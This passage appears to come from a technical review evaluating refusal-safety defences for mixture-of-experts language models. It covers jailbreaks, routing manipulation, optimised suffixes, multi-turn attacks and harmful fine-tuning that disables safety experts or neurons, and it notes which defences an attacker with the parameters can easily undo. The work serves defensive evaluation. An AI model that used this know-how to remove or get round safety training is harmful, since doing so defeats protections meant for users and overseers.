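where $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ are the experts' outputs. Suppose that an output of 1 means refusal and −1 means compliance, and that the router vectors differ by 0.5. If one expert refuses and the other complies, the contribution is 0.25. If the second expert's output is 0.8, so that it also leans strongly towards refusal, the contribution is only 0.025.

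Switching experts is therefore most harmful when the two experts disagree. This supports the idea behind MESA, because a switch does less harm when the replacement has also learned to refuse.

Robustness also depends on how the router divides inputs among the experts. Puigcerver and colleagues proved that with linear experts and a fixed division of the data, a model with $E$ experts can have a Lipschitz constant up to $\sqrt{E}$ times smaller than a comparable dense model's, or as little as a quarter of it with 16 experts. This reduction requires each expert's data to lie in directions that the other experts' data don't share. In a counterexample where two experts receive mirror-image inputs with the same targets, the dense model is less sensitive. The proof assumes a fixed division, so it doesn't cover the sudden swaps between experts that make top-k selection fragile.

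In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mixture-of-experts models resisted attacks better than dense models that used the same amount of computation, both before and after training on attacked images. This was true even though the attacks often changed the routes. The team concluded that the experts were largely redundant.

This is only weak evidence about refusal. The mixture-of-experts models had more parameters than the dense ones, so size could explain their advantage. SAFEx's masking experiment also suggests that experts may be less interchangeable for refusal than for recognising photographs.

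There is now evidence for this concern in language models. Meng and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which manipulating the routing, without access to the parameters, produced harmful answers.

### An attacker who knows about RASA

Liang and colleagues ran the most demanding test of any method covered here. Their attacker could see all the model's parameters, knew how RASA works and tried to defeat it. The attack succeeded 85 percent of the time on the original OLMoE, 60 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, and 12 percent after RASA.

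A general tendency to refuse can't easily explain the low figure. Full fine-tuning made models refuse far more harmless questions than RASA did, yet the attack still worked on most requests to the fully fine-tuned OLMoE. This result is better evidence for RASA than its perfect scores on the jailbreaks it was trained on.

But this was one attack on one small model. If the researchers used 100 requests, as in their main test, 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 20 percent. A defence can also make an automated search fail without removing the underlying weakness, so a different search might succeed.

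It is unclear which part of RASA provided the protection. Liang and colleagues credit the router phase, but they report the attack only on the complete method, not on a model with repaired experts and an untrained router. Their measurements suggest that the experts matter more. On jailbreaks, the RASA model's routing weights differed from the original's by only 0.004 to 0.006 nats, compared with 0.022 to 0.054 after full fine-tuning. This isn't conclusive, because even a small difference in weights can change which experts are selected.

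The results lack a comparison with the models in which the team retrained random experts. If those models had resisted the adaptive attack as well as they resisted unseen jailbreaks, we could conclude little from the result about RASA's choice of experts.

### New requests and new jailbreaks

An attacker can also vary the request or the style of the jailbreak. RASA handles new requests well. After training OLMoE on three jailbreaks, Liang and colleagues applied the same three to requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that has no requests in common with the training data. Harmlessness was 0.99 on FlipAttack, 0.97 on DeepInception and 0.87 on Persuasion, compared with 0.20–0.25 for the original model.

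Jailbreak styles not seen in training remained harder to defend against. When the team trained on only one of the three styles and tested on the other two, harmlessness ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 and averaged 0.15 higher than the original model's.

Liang and colleagues could easily have tested whether training on the three jailbreaks they kept helps against an unfamiliar one, by running a fourth on the trained model. Three other jailbreaks had succeeded on 70, 80 and 85 percent of requests to the original Qwen3-30B-A3B. The team left these out of the main experiments, saying that the excluded methods had lower success rates or took much longer to run. But two of the three worked more often on Qwen3 than Persuasion, which the team kept.

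### Attacks spread over a conversation

A conversation gives the attacker more opportunity, because each message can look harmless on its own. Liang and colleagues tested fixed conversations written by people and adaptive ones in which several cooperating language models plan the attack and revise it as the target responds. The table shows harmlessness, with a dash where they report no result.

| Model and training | Fixed conversations | Adaptive conversations | Over-refusal |
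|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| OLMoE, RASA on single prompts | – | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| OLMoE, RASA on fixed conversations | 0.68 | – | 0.14 |
| OLMoE, RASA-MT | – | 0.45–0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3, original | 0.06 | – | 0.05 |
| Qwen3, RASA on fixed conversations | 0.76 | – | 0.12 |

The scores of 0.68 and 0.76 come from RASA models that were retrained on successful attacks from the same collection of conversations and tested on others. RASA-MT likewise trains on conversations produced by the adaptive method, and it selects experts by how they respond to the whole conversation up to the last message. The table therefore shows how RASA performs after training on examples of the attack. When trained only on single prompts, it stopped only a fifth of adaptive attacks.

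Even RASA-MT failed about half the time. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between the fixed and adaptive results to the attacker's ability to adapt, but the original OLMoE also scored lower on the adaptive test. Training raised the score by 0.50 on fixed conversations and by 0.45 to 0.55 on adaptive ones, so it helped about equally on both.

They acknowledge that they don't know why the remaining attacks work. The conversation may cause the router to select experts other than the repaired ones, or the repaired experts may run without producing a refusal. A stronger routing constraint would help only in the first case. Recording which experts ran during the failed conversations would help distinguish the two cases.

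### MESA under rewriting, manipulation and masking

*MESA* tests its method against the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR and, only on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, against an attack that manipulates the router's choices. STAIR-DPO is a training method that compares pairs of answers and, like ordinary fine-tuning, does not take the model's experts into account.

| Training | Safe answers under PAIR, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Safe answers under PAIR, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Successful routing manipulation, DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
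|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 66.8% | not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.1% | 87.2% | 0% |
| GRPO | 55.3% | 91.4% | 22.7% |
| STAIR-DPO | 76.4% | 98.7% | 0% |
| SAFEx | 56.9% | 86.6% | 15.4% |
| MESA | 73.5% | 90.7% | 0% |

On DeepSeek, MESA beats ordinary fine-tuning by 13 points on WildJailbreak but falls slightly behind it under PAIR, where more than a quarter of MESA's answers are unsafe. MESA scored 100 percent on three sets of persuasive prompts built from the same requests, so averaging over all these sets would obscure that PAIR is the most effective attack. MESA still preserves DeepSeek's mathematical ability far better than ordinary fine-tuning or STAIR-DPO.

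MESA's developers take the zero under routing manipulation as proof that spreading safety over many experts protects against such attacks. But ordinary fine-tuning did equally well without choosing experts or setting routing targets, so the result doesn't show that MESA's design was responsible. The size of the improvement is also unknown, because there is no figure for the original model.

The number of prompts matters for interpreting that zero. The rates for SAFEx and GRPO were 15.38 and 22.73 percent, which correspond to 2 in 13 and 5 in 22. A single set would need at least 286 prompts to produce both rates, so the developers probably counted different numbers of prompts for different models. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero in 22 with a rate of up to about 13 percent.

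The expert-masking tests are more informative about spreading safety across experts. In these tests, MESA mostly stayed safer than SAFEx and the original models. In most settings, disabling the experts most active on safety prompts reduced safety more than disabling random ones, which suggests that some experts matter more than others. Qwen3 held up well on simpler harmful prompts but became much less safe on Strata's more complex jailbreaks, even when the disabled experts were chosen at random, while DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

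But the developers disabled at most 10 of the most active experts, and MESA trains hundreds, so this is a mild test of whether MESA has spread safety widely. An attacker who knew about MESA would measure which experts matter after training and disable more of them.

In another test on DeepSeek, the developers changed the balance between routed and shared experts by multiplying the routed experts' output by 0.5 or 1.5. MESA's safety scores on WildJailbreak were 93.1 and 96.1 percent, respectively, compared with 40.2 and 49.4 percent for the original model. This suggests that MESA's refusals don't depend on a precise balance between the two kinds of experts. The changes did damage other abilities, and MESA's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 42.1 percent to 25.6 and 36.0 percent.

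### SEAL under optimised suffixes

Meng and colleagues tested SEAL on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with optimised suffixes, strings that an automated search adds to the end of a prompt.

| Version | Success without suffix | Success with suffix | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28% | 40% | 6 of 50 |
| SEAL | 8% | 8% | 0 of 50 |
| SEAL++ | 6% | 14% | 4 of 50 |

SEAL's rate didn't rise, but the sample is too small for much confidence. Four successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 19 percent, and SEAL++'s seven are compatible with about 7 to 26 percent. These ranges overlap too much to tell which version is more resistant.

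The attack was also weak. It raised the undefended model's rate by only 12 points, while the attack used to test RASA reached 85 percent on the original OLMoE. If an attack fails on 60 percent of requests to a model with no added defence, its failure on a defended model is weaker evidence that the defence works.

How much the test shows also depends on which model the search targeted. Suffixes optimised on the undefended model might simply fail to transfer to SEAL, so optimising them on the SEAL model itself would be a much better test. Meng and colleagues summarise the experiment in one sentence, without naming the model or specifying whether SEAL was applied during the search. They acknowledge that they haven't tested an attacker who exploits the way SEAL++ marks safety neurons.

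### Attackers who can also edit the model

An attacker who has downloaded a model can modify it as well as prompt it. For SEAL, Meng and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning alone and combined with disabling safety neurons in the shared experts, the routed experts or both. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the table shows the highest success rate of the four.

| Model | No defence | SEAL | SEAL++ |
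|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 94.1% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.8% | 48.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.4% | 77.4% | 68.8% |

Only GLM keeps much of its protection. The choice of attack matters most on Qwen1.5-MoE. The paper highlights that SEAL++ reduces the attack success rate on this model from 94.1 to 44.7 percent when the attacker fine-tunes it and disables neurons in both kinds of expert. But fine-tuning alone succeeds 72.5 percent of the time against the same defended model, so an attacker would have no reason to disable neurons as well.

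Meng and colleagues also claim that SEAL++ makes attacks that disable neurons at least 4.3 times harder on DeepSeekMoE, measuring difficulty by how many neurons an attacker has to disable to reach a given success rate. But the figure is the ratio of two success rates, 73.7 and 17.3 percent, after attacks of the same size. It shows that the attack succeeded less often, but not how many more neurons the attacker would have to disable to reach the same success rate.

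Anyone with access to the parameters can also easily undo RASA's protection. In the earlier necessity test, returning the repaired experts to their original values removed most of the protection, while returning the same number of random experts left harmlessness at 0.92. The refusals therefore depend on a limited group of experts, which is the weakness that MESA tries to avoid.

### What a convincing test would include

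In all these tests, the people who developed the defence also chose the attack. They have little incentive to spend months trying to break their own method, and even careful developers may overlook a weakness they didn't design for. An independent team should run the attacks, with full knowledge of the defence and enough time to try new approaches after the first ones fail.

A team testing routing constraints against adversarial inputs would first need to show that each attack works on the undefended model. It would then optimise the attack against the defended model, including any software that adjusts the routing, and report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, the final figure depends as much on how many attempts were allowed as on the defence.

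An evaluation should include some attacks that target routing and some that ignore it, since a jailbreak can succeed even when the router selects the intended experts. A request should count as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, because an attacker needs only one method to work. If three attacks succeed on 12, 10 and 8 percent of requests, the combined rate can range from 12 percent, if the strongest attack succeeds on every request that the others do, to 30 percent, if no two attacks succeed on the same request.

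Tests also need larger samples. At a true success rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is about 8 points with 50 requests and about 3 points with 400. Researchers should repeat the training too, because two runs of the same method can produce models with different weaknesses.

The comparison models matter as much as the attacks. One should be fine-tuned normally on the same data and adjusted to refuse harmless requests as often as the constrained model does. Another should be trained by updating the same number of experts, chosen at random. Without these controls, an evaluation can credit the routing constraint with protection that any additional safety training would have provided.

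Finally, the testers should record the selected experts and the logit gaps at the cut-off for every successful attack. If the safety experts were not selected, a wider gap or a shared expert might help. If they ran and the model still complied, the developer has to train those experts better.
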